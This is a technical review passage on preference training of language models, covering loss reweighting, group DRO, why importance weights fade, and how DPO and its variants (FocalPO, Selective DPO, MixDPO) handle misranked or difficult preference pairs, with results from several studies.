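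Weighting each example by the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in training is correct in theory but unstable with small samples, because a few examples with large weights can dominate. A common compromise is to raise the ratio to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, a weight of 10 becomes about 3. The ratio also reflects only how often a case occurs, so a kind of emergency that is equally rare in training and in use gets a weight of 1, however severe the consequences of a bad answer.

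Class-balanced weights start from the idea that examples in a large class overlap, so that each new one adds less. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019) defines the effective number of n examples as

E = (1 − bⁿ) / (1 − b)

and weights each class by 1/E. The constant b is between 0 and 1, and reflects how many distinct examples a class is supposed to contain: 1/(1 − b). If b = 0, a single example represents the whole class and every class gets the same weight. As b approaches 1, all examples count as distinct and the weights approach the inverse of the class sizes. For 20 rare and 980 common examples that otherwise contribute equally, the choice of b has a large effect:

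| b | Effective number, rare | Effective number, common | Weight of a rare example relative to a common one | Gradient share of the rare examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 0.99 | 18 | 100 | 5.5 | 10% |
| 0.999 | 19.8 | 625 | 32 | 39% |
| close to 1 | 20 | 980 | 49 | 50% |

The class sizes alone do not determine b, so someone has to choose it. This formula and focal loss remain standard reference points, and *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) presents them side by side.

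Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, avoids fixed weights. Developers divide the data into groups in advance, and training minimizes the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest one:

minimize over models: max over groups g of (average loss on g)

A group of any size thus gains influence when the model does badly on it. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that the plain version of this method fails for large networks. Such a network can fit its training data perfectly, so the loss goes to zero for every group and no group has a high loss to give it more influence. The network still does badly on new examples from some groups.

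Group DRO worked once training was restrained by early stopping or an unusually strong L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters. Accuracy on the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. Researchers have since adapted both class-balanced weights and group DRO to preference pairs.

### Why the effect of weights can fade

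Byrd and Lipton (2019) showed in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that this problem also affects fixed weights. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 small pictures of each, using 17 weightings from 256:1 in favor of cats to 256:1 in favor of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had disappeared.

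By then the weights mattered about as little as the random starting point. For the average test picture, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, while 78% of models with the same weighting but different random seeds agreed. (The first figure uses a majority vote over nine seeds for each weighting, so the two are not strictly comparable.)

Weights matter when a model cannot fit every training example. A straight line fitted to a curve must be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. A network that can classify every training example correctly does not have to trade some errors for others. Byrd and Lipton also removed part of one class and tried to compensate by reducing the weight of the other, but the network still favored the larger class. Of the two changes, only removing examples had a permanent effect on its predictions. An L2 penalty preserved some of the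 weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain the fading mathematically. Let u be an example's classification margin, the amount by which the model's score favors the correct label. For a well-learned example, the ordinary loss is close to e^(−u). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

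w · e^(−u) = e^(−(u − log w))

so the weight has the same effect as subtracting log w from the margin. For a weight of 256, this is about 5.5. Once the network classifies everything correctly, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up its parameters, which increases all the margins and the gaps between them. A fixed shift of 5.5 eventually becomes negligible. The examples with the smallest margins, those closest to the boundary between the classes, then dominate the gradient whatever their weights.

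Xu and colleagues prove that the boundary of a linear model settles where the smallest margin is as large as possible, regardless of how the examples are weighted. They prove a similar result about the size of the margin for neural networks, assuming that the network separates the data and is trained with a penalty that shrinks towards zero. Weighting can still change how quickly training converges, and it is faster when examples near the boundary get more weight.

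The proof also shows when weights have a lasting effect. If no boundary can separate the data, the weights determine the compromise among examples. If training stops early or a strong penalty keeps the parameters small, the margins never grow large enough to make the weights irrelevant. Xu and colleagues note that this lasting effect may not help, since early stopping and strong penalties also reduce the margins.

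### Preference training probably stops before the fading begins

The experiments behind this result used far more training than preference optimization usually does. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, an early language model, to tell whether two sentences mean the same thing. Developers usually fine-tune BERT on such a task for three or four passes through the data, but the models with the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. In all the experiments, the weights' effect began to fade long after the network had classified every training example correctly.

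Many DPO runs make one pass over the training data and end with small margins. Qu and colleagues' measurements imply an average margin of about 0.65, far smaller than a shift of 5.5. Even a weight of 2 is equivalent to a shift of 0.7, about as large as that average, although the exponential formula is only a rough guide at such small margins. Weights set by hand should therefore still have most of their effect when a typical DPO run ends. The single pass also provides the early stopping that group DRO needed.

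Noisy labels are a weaker reason to expect the weights to keep their effect. If similar pairs have contradictory labels, a model that learns general rules cannot fit all of them, and the weights determine which ones it fits. But when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in their cat and dog data, the effect of the weights still faded because the network memorized the wrong labels. Preference data is probably much noisier than that, since the scoring model that Djuhera and colleagues used disagreed with 20–30% of recorded choices. With enough passes through the data, a large language model could memorize those pairs too. So the weights keep their effect mainly because training is short. Nothing in DPO's loss would preserve that effect in a long run, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

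This is an inference from classifiers, and it also means that the method of reweighting could matter. Multiplying a pair's loss by 16 gives the model one large update, while repeating the pair 16 times gives it 16 chances to memorize the wording. Repetition is therefore closer to the long training in which the effect of the weights faded.

Short training may also make focal loss and hard example mining less helpful for rare preference pairs than they were for rare objects. Lin and colleagues' standard run made 90,000 updates of 16 pictures each on a set of about 115,000, so the detector went through the data about 12 times. If it missed an object on one pass, that object got a high weight on the next. In a single pass over preference pairs, both methods can use only what the model has learned from other pairs.

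### Severe errors that training fails to correct

Detectors and image classifiers score one example at a time. Pairwise ranking is more like preference optimization, because a classifier learns to score positive examples, such as pictures of melanoma, above negative ones. Researchers measure success by AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. AUC is useful when positives are rare, because a classifier that labels everything negative can have high accuracy but an AUC of only 50%.

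In *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) study why training directly on such pairs often goes wrong. They define the margin m of a pair as the positive example's score minus the negative one's, and the weight as minus the slope of the loss, as in preference optimization. They then measure how far the average update moves the model in the parameter-space direction that most quickly reduces the loss from severely misranked pairs.

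In a "bad region", severe errors are common but the average update does little to correct them. The gradients of the misranked pairs may cancel or point elsewhere, or the loss may give those pairs too little weight. Only random variation between batches can then move the model in the right direction, and this variation can also collapse. A batch of B positive and B negative examples contains B² pairs but only 2B examples, so the variance of the update is normally proportional to 1/B. In the worst case, the effects of individual examples disappear, only the effects of particular combinations of examples remain, and the variance is proportional to 1/B². The minimum time the model needs to move a given distance then grows with B² instead of B. In a simple simulation with B = 8, 76% of runs escaped from a bad region under normal variation and 3% under collapsed variation.

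Measurements on real networks support the first part of this account better than the second. In bad regions, the variance fell somewhat faster than 1/B but much more slowly than 1/B². Chen, Yang and colleagues also added random movement along the correcting direction to 40 training runs that had started badly. This clearly helped 8 runs and harmed 19, while random movement in all directions helped one and harmed one. The direction they identified matters, but adding variation along it evidently does not reliably fix bad runs.

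The weight each pair gets also depends on the shape of the loss. Of the five losses the study compares (logistic, squared, hinge, exponential and squared hinge), only squared hinge gives steadily more weight to worse errors and none to pairs that are already well separated. As m falls from −4 to −8, its weight rises from 10 to 18, while the weight of DPO's logistic loss rises by less than 2%. With the plain hinge loss, if every pair in a batch is short of the target margin, the update depends only on the average gradient of each class, not on which pairs are worst.

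Chen, Yang and colleagues tested these five losses on 8 vision tasks and 8 language tasks, with five random seeds. The vision tasks included classifying skin lesions, eye disease and similar dog breeds, using ResNet50 and DenseNet121. The language tasks included detecting fear in online comments and judging whether one sentence follows from another, using DistilBERT and the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5. Each run either trained on pairs from the start or began with a warm-up phase of ordinary classification.

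Squared hinge gave the highest AUC in 18 of the 25 combinations of task and network. When training started directly with pairs, it beat the logistic loss in 23 of the 25. Some of the gaps were large:

| Task and network | Positives in the training data | Logistic, direct | Squared hinge, direct | Ordinary classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare dog breeds, ResNet50 | 3% | 93.7% | 95.8% | 91.3% |
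| Fear in comments, Qwen2.5 | 1.4% | 92.7% | 96.3% | 95.2% |
| One sentence follows from another (ANLI, round 1), Qwen2.5 | 43% | 77.8% | 86.9% | 86.0% |
| Contradiction between sentences (WANLI), DistilBERT | 50% | 77.9% | 82.1% | 82.4% |

In the third row of the table, warm-up raised accuracy with the logistic loss from 77.8% to 83.1%, closing much of the gap with squared hinge, which stayed at 86.5%. Supervised fine-tuning is the nearest equivalent in preference training, but it teaches a model to imitate good answers rather than to tell them from bad ones.

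These results are weaker evidence about rarity than the study's emphasis on class imbalance suggests. The training data was evenly balanced in 10 of the 16 tasks. In all 16, positive examples made up a quarter of every batch, so sampling had already corrected most of any imbalance. Squared hinge won all six comparisons in which positives made up less than 15% of the data, but it also won 10 of the 15 balanced ones. Its main advantage seems to be on difficult pairs, whether or not they are rare. Tuning may also explain part of the advantage. The researchers tuned the target margin of the hinge losses but describe no equivalent scale for the logistic loss, and Tang and colleagues found that preference losses perform similarly once each has its own best β.

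The study trained classifiers, not chat models, and two differences limit what we can infer from it about DPO. In ranking, one badly scored example affects every pair that includes it, whereas preference pairs usually don't share responses, so the argument about collapsing variance doesn't apply directly. The flattening of the logistic weight also matters less in DPO, because few margins are likely to become negative enough for this to happen at the usual values of β.

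A more basic difference is that a classifier's margin measures the current gap between two scores, while DPO's margin measures change relative to the reference model. A severe classification error therefore has a strongly negative margin, and usually a high weight, from the first update. In DPO, every pair starts at m = 0, however badly the model misranks it, so replacing the logistic loss with squared hinge would still give all pairs the same starting weight. SimPO is closer to the classifiers in this respect because it uses the model's own probabilities.

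## An experiment in which DPO rarely corrected misranked pairs

DPO can raise a pair's margin throughout training and still leave the rejected response more probable than the chosen one. In a 2024 study, Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens. The usual assumption at the time was that preference training teaches a model to make better answers more probable than worse ones.

The experiment's main measure is ranking accuracy, the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Random guessing would score 50%. Unlike the margin, ranking accuracy does not depend on the reference model.

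### Public models barely beat a coin toss

Chen and colleagues first tested public models on samples from six preference datasets. Tuned models such as Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO scored below 60% on nearly all of them. The exception was a synthetic dataset on which Zephyr scored 95%, up from 94% before DPO. On test pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, DPO changed Zephyr's score from 49.5% to 50.9% and Tulu 2 7B's from 51.8% to 51.4%. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, differences this small could be due to chance.

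These scores use the average log-probability per token. With total log-probabilities, both models score 46–47% before and after DPO, which is below chance. Chosen responses tend to be longer, and each extra token lowers a response's total probability. Chen and colleagues report both versions because the total gives the model's actual chance of writing a response, and it is unclear how to sample text using the per-token average.

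A low score could mean that training fell short of its goal, or that the goal itself allows wrong rankings. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues worked out the idealized ranking accuracy, the score of a model that optimizes the DPO objective perfectly. If a is the share of raters who prefer the chosen response, this ideal model satisfies

log(p(y⁺)/p(y⁻)) = log(p₀(y⁺)/p₀(y⁻)) + (1/β) log(a/(1 − a))

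The last term is the largest misranking that perfect training can correct. With β = 0.1 and three out of four raters favoring the preferred response, it is about 11. If all four agree, it is infinite, so Chen and colleagues added 0.001 to the share of raters who disagree, which gives about 69.

They applied the formula to Alpaca Farm, a dataset with several human ratings for each pair. Zephyr ranked 54% of the pairs correctly by per-token likelihood, while the ideal accuracy was between 86% and 100%, depending on β. Across four public models, the actual accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points below the median ideal.

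These gaps are probably too large. Four unanimous raters don't show that 99.9% of people would agree. If the true share were 85%, the largest correctable misranking would be 17, not 69. The ideal also assumes that the model trained on the test pairs, and the public models probably didn't.

### Fewer than 10% corrected

Chen and colleagues avoided this second problem by training models themselves and measuring how they ranked the training pairs. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO, using three random seeds for each model. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia for five passes through the data and Llama 2 for one. They then tracked 1,000 of the training pairs, grouped by whether the starting model and the model at that point in training each ranked them correctly.

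The loss fell steadily, but few rankings changed. When the loss on held-out pairs reached its lowest point, usually after one pass, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it originally misranked. Most of the progress came from larger margins on pairs it already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the model was already overfitting. The main plot shows one seed of Pythia, and the other runs follow a similar pattern.

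### How low the loss must go

Theorem 4.1 of the study gives the loss at which a misranked pair changes order. Let c be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus its log-probability for the chosen one, so that c is positive for a misranked pair. The margin can then be written as

m = β [ log(p(y⁺)/p(y⁻)) + c ]

Only the first term in the brackets changes during training. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the second as a constant offset for each example. The ranking flips when the two responses are equally probable. At that point the first term is zero, so the margin is βc and the loss is −log σ(βc). The pair is therefore in the right order exactly when its loss is at most this value.

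The same step gives the pair's implicit weight at the turning point, σ(−βc). The last column of the table shows how much the falling weight slows the pair down. It compares the number of small updates the pair needs with the number it would need if its weight stayed at 0.5. Both numbers assume that only the pair's own gradient moves it and that the gradient's length stays constant.

| c | β | Margin needed | Loss needed | Weight at that point | Updates needed, relative to a constant weight |
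|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.05 times |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 1.4 times |
| 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 15 times |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 1.15 times |
| 450 | 0.01 | 4.5 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 10 times |

At c = 50 and β = 0.1, the pair's own gradient has almost vanished before the ranking turns.

The hinge and squared losses are worse in this respect because they stop raising the margin at m = 1. If βc is greater than 1, a pair can reach the target of either loss and still be misranked. Chen and colleagues prove this for IPO, which uses the squared loss.

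At the start of training, DPO gives every pair the same weight of 0.5, even one with c = 50, because the weight depends on a pair's margin and not its ranking. The two are easy to confuse, and two papers make claims that are not true at this stage. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, write that DPO's gradient emphasizes misranked pairs, while Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write that it is small when the reference model misranks a pair badly.

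### Fading weights are only part of the explanation

The theorem gives the distance a pair has to move, but it doesn't explain why so few pairs move that far. At β = 0.01, which is closer to the values that work best for many recent models, a pair with c = 50 would still have a weight of 0.38 when its ranking became correct. Something other than a low weight must be keeping many of the pairs misranked at such settings.

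Three of the hardest pairs for Pythia, which Chen and colleagues print in full, failed in a different way. Their values of c are between 419 and 458. At the best checkpoint, their losses, averaged over three seeds, were 3.05, 2.2 and 0.95. A pair that training has not moved has a loss of 0.69, so on average these pairs had moved in the wrong direction. Their losses correspond to weights of roughly 0.95, 0.89 and 0.61, all above the starting weight, but the combined effect of the other pairs was still stronger than theirs.

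The examples also show that a large c does not always mean a serious mistake. In the pair with the highest loss, a user says they will check whether a VPN service is trustworthy. The chosen response is a long paragraph of advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." Almost any model would assign a higher probability to the two-word reply than to one particular long paragraph. Chen and colleagues note that the hard pairs are much longer than the easy ones.

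A small c doesn't guarantee that DPO will correct a pair either. One pair with c = 0.26 needed almost no change, but its average loss rose to 0.86. In this pair, a user asks for heavy things to put inside a piano. The chosen response suggests calling it "a dumpster fire piano", while the rejected one warns about injury. The label is doubtful, and failing to learn it may have done no harm.

### What later studies found

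Later studies confirm that DPO leaves many pairs misranked, including in newer models. Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs to which DPO had given a positive margin, the rejected response still had the higher average log-probability per token, so length alone cannot explain the misranking.

Yang and colleagues found that c varies widely between pairs for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with a standard deviation of 47. They report that for 45.5% of pairs, even the ideal solution of the older reinforcement learning procedure would prefer the rejected response at β = 0.1. This figure depends on the rewards they used, which differ by only 0.02 on average between the two responses in a pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that difference means people choose the better response 50.5% of the time, which is implausibly close to chance. The 45.5% is therefore better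 read as roughly the share of pairs that the starting model misranked.

Their training runs support the idea that pairs stall near the turning point. They first fine-tuned the starting model on rejected responses, so that it misranked 53–60% of pairs, and then applied DPO. The share of pairs that had improved but were still misranked rose early in training, and many of these pairs then got stuck just short of the correct order.

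Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the mechanism more directly in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* by changing DPO to treat c as zero whenever the reference model misranks a pair. Such a pair starts with a weight above one half, and its weight is still one half when the model begins to rank it correctly. Llama 3 8B trained this way ranked 60.4% of evaluation pairs correctly, against 55.9% with ordinary DPO and otherwise identical training. The fading weight clearly matters, but removing it still left about 40% of pairs misranked.

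A better reference model doesn't solve the problem. Yuan and colleagues found that even a version of Llama 3 already trained with SimPO misranked about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs. Their illustration of the fading weight uses β = 1, which makes the fading look more severe than it usually is. A pair that has moved from c = 3 to c = 1 has a weight of only 0.12 at β = 1, but 0.495 at β = 0.01.

Researchers mainly disagree about whether the ranking is the right thing to measure. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyzes DPO as a method for predicting judgements, where the sign of the margin is the prediction. By that standard, a pair with a positive margin is correct whatever the two probabilities are. Other researchers accept the criticism and have changed the loss in opposite ways. Liu and colleagues give less weight to pairs with negative margins, whereas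 Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, adds a penalty while a pair remains misranked.

### Better answers without better rankings

A model can improve a great deal even when few rankings change. In Meng and colleagues' experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 8.4% to 15.1%, although it left many pairs misranked.

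This is possible because users see samples from all the answers a model might give, while a preference pair contains only two of them. Suppose 60% of a model's answers to some kind of request are bad, and training lowers the log-probability of every bad answer by 3 relative to every good one. The share of bad answers falls to 7%, but a pair that started with c = 50 is still misranked, with a gap of 47.

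Chen and colleagues compared win rate and ranking accuracy during Pythia's training, using GPT-4 to judge 500 responses. Both rose at first. Later, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy and the loss on held-out pairs kept improving. The researchers suspect that pushing margins too far from the reference model damages the general writing ability the model acquired earlier. Training only to correct more rankings could therefore make responses worse.

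The original experiment also used only one dataset and three models that are now old, and Chen and colleagues say that their results describe behavior on the training pairs, not on new requests. They call the HH-RLHF data the "helpful set" in their appendix, so the experiment may have contained few or no comparisons collected for safety.

### A rare safety pair that starts out badly wrong

Suppose a prompt asks for methods of self-harm, the chosen response is a short supportive answer, and the rejected response is a short harmful one. Even if the starting model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.999 and the supportive one 0.001, c is only about 7. At β = 0.1, the model starts to prefer the supportive answer once the margin passes 0.7, where the pair still has a weight of 0.33. Completely reversing the original odds takes a margin of 1.4, where the weight is 0.20. The falling weight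 slows the correction a little but doesn't stop it.

The bigger obstacle is that a rare pair contributes very few gradients. The average shift of about 65 in Qu and colleagues' Llama 3 run was far more than this pair needs, but it came from hundreds of updates on related pairs. Those updates help a rare safety pair only if what the model learns from common requests carries over to it. If it doesn't, the pair may get only one update of its own, at a weight near 0.5. If the common pairs also push the model in the opposite direction, even a weight near 1 may not be enough.

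When answers are long, the fading weight can make a ranking hard to correct. If the supportive answer is several paragraphs long and the harmful one a single sentence, c could easily be 50 or more, and at β = 0.1 the pair's own gradient would almost disappear before the ranking flipped. But in that case the ranking is a poor measure of safety, and it is more useful to sample many answers to the request and count the harmful ones.

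Yuan and colleagues warn that giving such pairs more weight, as their change to DPO does, may amplify wrong labels when the reference model was right to disagree. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) takes the opposite approach and treats comparisons that the model contradicts as possible label errors. In language-model tests with deliberately flipped labels, the method corrected only 3–5% of comparisons, and 26–51% of those corrections fell on flipped labels. The rest fell on labels that nobody had flipped. Some of these may have been wrong in the original data, but they could also include correctly labeled safety pairs that contradict what the model has learned.

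## Four studies that disagree about difficult pairs

DPO leaves many pairs unlearned. Four groups of researchers have each tried a different way of handling difficult pairs: giving them less weight, discarding them, training on almost nothing else, or no longer treating them as comparisons. All four report better results than ordinary DPO, but much of their disagreement comes from measuring difficulty differently.

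### FocalPO: less weight for the largest errors

Liu and colleagues designed FocalPO after reading that DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs. They concluded that training should spend less effort on pairs the model gets wrong. With p = σ(m) as before, DPO's loss is −log p, and FocalPO's is

−p^γ log p

The factor p^γ shrinks the loss when p is small, whereas focal loss, with its factor (1 − p)^γ, does the opposite.

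The slope of p with respect to m is p(1 − p), so the product rule gives the implicit weight two terms: p^γ(1 − p) from the logarithm and γ p^γ(1 − p) log p from the new factor. Together they make

weight = p^γ (1 − p)(1 + γ log p)

With γ = 0 this is 1 − p, DPO's usual weight. Liu and colleagues used γ = 0.05. They also tested the original focal factor with γ = 1 to see what happens when training instead favors pairs with negative margins.

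| Margin | DPO | FocalPO (γ = 0.05) | Focal factor (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| −2.2 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 1.02 |
| −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

At γ = 0.05, FocalPO's weight peaks at a margin of about −2.2. Liu and colleagues write that the peak is close to zero and that the method shifts the focus to pairs the model already ranks correctly. That is an overstatement, because a pair at −2.2 still gets seven times the weight of a pair at +2.2, compared with nine times under DPO.

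For rare pairs, the change matters only if training has pushed them far in the wrong direction. In the earlier example of 20 rare pairs among 1,000, with the common pairs at a margin of 0.5 and the rare ones at 0, the rare share is 2.6% under both FocalPO and DPO. If the rare pairs are at −4 instead, their share is 3.5% under FocalPO and 5.0% under DPO.

The benchmark gains are larger than these weights would suggest. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate rose from 48.2% to 54.7% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 20.6% to 22.5% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 1.5 and 0.7 points. For margins between −0.5 and 0.5, FocalPO's weights are only 5–9% below DPO's, which is much like slightly lowering the learning rate. Unless many pairs had strongly negative margins, the weighting can hardly explain a gain of 6.5 points. Liu and colleagues report a single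 score for each method and no measure of variation between runs.

The test that favored negative margins did worse than ordinary DPO, but it changed DPO's weights drastically, while FocalPO changes them only slightly in the other direction. With the focal factor at γ = 1, a pair with a margin of −2.2 gets about 50 times the weight of a pair at +2.2. The test also reduced the weights of pairs with small positive margins by about a third, yet used the same learning rate as FocalPO. Strongly favoring negative margins may well be harmful, but mildly favoring them has not been tested.

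### Selective DPO: discarding the harder half

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, went further and discarded difficult pairs. They first checked that difficulty is a stable property of a pair. For each of 300 test pairs, they recorded the point in training after which the margin stayed above 0.4. They repeated this across 40 runs, training four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on ten random subsets each. The pairs reached that point in much the same order every time. None of the 300 pairs was in the training data, so this measures how soon training on other pairs carries over to a new one.

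Checking every pair after every update takes a lot of compute, so Selective DPO uses a measure that takes less. It splits the training data randomly into halves, trains a DPO model on each half, and computes each model's loss on the half it was not trained on. Three splits give six models and three losses for every pair. Selective DPO uses the average of these three losses, called the validation loss, as the pair's difficulty. This average has a correlation of about 0.93 with the slower measure. Selective DPO then trains a new model only on the pairs with the lowest validation loss, starting with the easiest.

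Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, kept only the easiest half of UltraFeedback. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral 7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama 3 8B. They acknowledge that part of this gain comes from longer answers, and the length-corrected gains were 12.0 and 6.7 points. On Arena-Hard, Selective DPO scored 17.0% and 24.1%, compared with 10.4% and 15.9% for DPO and 16.6% and 23.4% for SimPO, so a different loss can get most of that improvement without discarding any data. Nearly all the benefit of Selective DPO came from leaving out the difficult pairs rather than from sorting the easy ones.

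Gao and colleagues tested whether the difficult pairs did harm because their labels were wrong. They flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of Argilla-7k, a small dataset with a reputation for quality, and performance still dropped when training reached those pairs. They take this as evidence that label errors are not the main cause.

The test rules out less than that, because flipping also makes every correct label wrong. If 30% of the labels in that group were wrong, flipping them all would leave 70% wrong. Flipping can help only if more than half were wrong. In a more selective test, which gives better evidence, flipping only the UltraFeedback labels that a reward model flagged as suspicious raised the length-corrected win rate slightly, from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama. Changing the learning rate didn't prevent the drop either, nor did mixing random pairs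 into each batch to avoid an abrupt move from easy data to hard.

Gao and colleagues conclude that difficult pairs exceed what the model can learn. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on Argilla-7k, from the easiest pair to the hardest. The win rate peaked after 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion, with each peak taken from a curve fitted to ten runs. The trend supports the idea that a pair is difficult only relative to a model. It also suggests that much larger models might gain little from discarding pairs, though three sizes from one family are too few to extrapolate from confidently.

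### Training on the hardest tenth

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, did almost the opposite. They used a model already trained with DPO to compute each pair's margin, which they call the implicit reward gap. They then trained other models on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins.

The validation loss in Selective DPO is −log σ(m), which rises as the margin m falls. Both groups therefore rank pairs by the same formula, though they compute it with different models. Qi and colleagues keep the end of the ranking that Gao and colleagues discard.

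Their justification is DPO's implicit weight, σ(−m). Among pairs with a gap of zero or more, this weight is largest at zero, so pairs with small gaps should give the strongest learning signal. But the gap and its weight come from the model that selected the pairs. The model being trained still starts by weighting every pair equally.

The argument also excludes negative gaps as undesirable, but the selection procedure sorts by signed value and so picks the most negative gaps first. A negative gap means that the selector disagrees with the recorded choice. If the selector disagreed with 20–30% of choices, as the scoring model of Djuhera and colleagues did, every pair in the chosen tenth would have a negative gap, and the theory would apply to none of them.

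Qi and colleagues report that the selected tenth beat the full data in over 67.5% of cases, but their detailed results are more mixed. They trained reward models on four datasets and tested them on RewardBench, which checks how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Counting overall scores, the selected tenth beat the full data in 11 of 20 comparisons, but it had the better overall score on only one dataset. It did better when they used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, winning seven of eight comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.

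Length-corrected win rate rose most on Skywork, a synthetic dataset of 77,000 pairs, from 18.1% with the full data to 20.6% with the selected tenth. A random tenth of Skywork scored 19.6%, so over half of that gain came from using less data. On UltraFeedback, which all four studies used, the selected tenth and the full data both scored 18.4%. Still, the selected tenth beat a random tenth on all four datasets, by 0.9 to 1.3 points, which is hard to reconcile with the view that difficult pairs are useless or harmful.

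However, there seems to be a limit to how narrow the selection can be. On SHP, a dataset of 385,000 human preferences, cutting the selection from the hardest 10% to the hardest 5% lowered the reward model's overall accuracy from 70.6% to 62.8%. A shortage of data can't be the reason, because the hardest 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and fewer than 8,000 pairs from Skywork were enough for 75.9%. More likely, many of the very hardest pairs have wrong or meaningless labels.

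Qi and colleagues also tested Selective DPO and found it worse than their own method. But they kept only 10% of the pairs for every selection method, whereas Gao and colleagues kept 50% and had already found that keeping too few pairs, all of them very easy, lowers performance. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether easy or difficult pairs are more valuable.

### MixDPO: imitating instead of comparing

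*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures difficulty without training a model, using the scores that an AI judge gave the two responses when the dataset was built. A pair counts as difficult when the gap between its scores is small. In both UltraFeedback and Argilla-7k, about half the pairs have a gap below 1 point.

Pang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on three sets of 5,000 pairs, with large, medium and small gaps. The win rate fell as the gap shrank. They suspect that two similar responses cause likelihood displacement, in which training makes even the chosen response less probable.

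The paper's method, MixDPO, runs DPO on the pairs with larger gaps, starting with the largest. For the roughly 7,400 UltraFeedback pairs with a gap below 0.5, it uses supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. With Llama 3 8B, MixDPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.4%, against 9.4% for DPO. When the DPO stage was kept the same, fine-tuning on the chosen responses from difficult pairs gave a better length-corrected result than dropping those pairs. But on Arena-Hard, the score fell from 20.4% to 16.6% for Llama and stayed about the same for Mistral.

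Imitation also helps only when it is used on a small share of the pairs. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold so that a quarter of the pairs went to imitation, the win rate dropped to 6.5%. With half the pairs it was 3.8%, no better than before preference training. A model that imitated all the chosen responses and made no comparisons scored 0.3%. These results make it doubtful that imitation lets the model learn something special from the difficult pairs. A short final stage of imitation may simply stabilize the model after DPO, and Pang and colleagues did not test whether imitating the same number of easy pairs would have worked as well.

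They also reran Selective DPO, with the newer GPT-4.1 as the judge. For Llama 3 8B, it raised the raw win rate from 16.8% to 30.4% but lowered the length-corrected one slightly, from 9.4% to 8.9%. For Mistral, the length-corrected rate fell from 5.1% to 3.9%. Longer answers may therefore account for more of Selective DPO's advantage than its developers thought. (On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the rerun had a raw win rate of 1.1%, against 20.3% for DPO. That looks more like a failed run than a fair measurement.)

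### Four meanings of "difficult"

| Method | What makes a pair difficult | What happens to it | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FocalPO (Liu and colleagues) | Its margin is strongly negative at that moment in training | It gets less weight | 7 and 8 billion parameters |
| Selective DPO (Gao and colleagues) | Models trained on other pairs from the same data have a high loss on it | It is left out | 3 to 14 billion |
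| Reward-gap selection (Qi and colleagues) | A separate, finished model gives it a small or negative margin | It is kept, and easier pairs are left out | Reward models of 2 billion, chat models of 8 billion |
| MixDPO (Pang and colleagues) | A judge gave the two responses nearly equal scores | The model imitates the chosen response | 7 and 8 billion |

The same pair can be difficult by some of these measures and easy by others. Gao and colleagues show a pair from Argilla-7k whose prompt asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The chosen answer is correct and the rejected one is badly wrong. A competent judge would score the two far apart, so MixDPO would treat the pair as easy. By validation loss, the pair is difficult for Mistral 7B and falls close to the point where Gao and colleagues found that performance starts to decline. FocalPO would give it a nearly normal weight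 if its margin stayed near zero.

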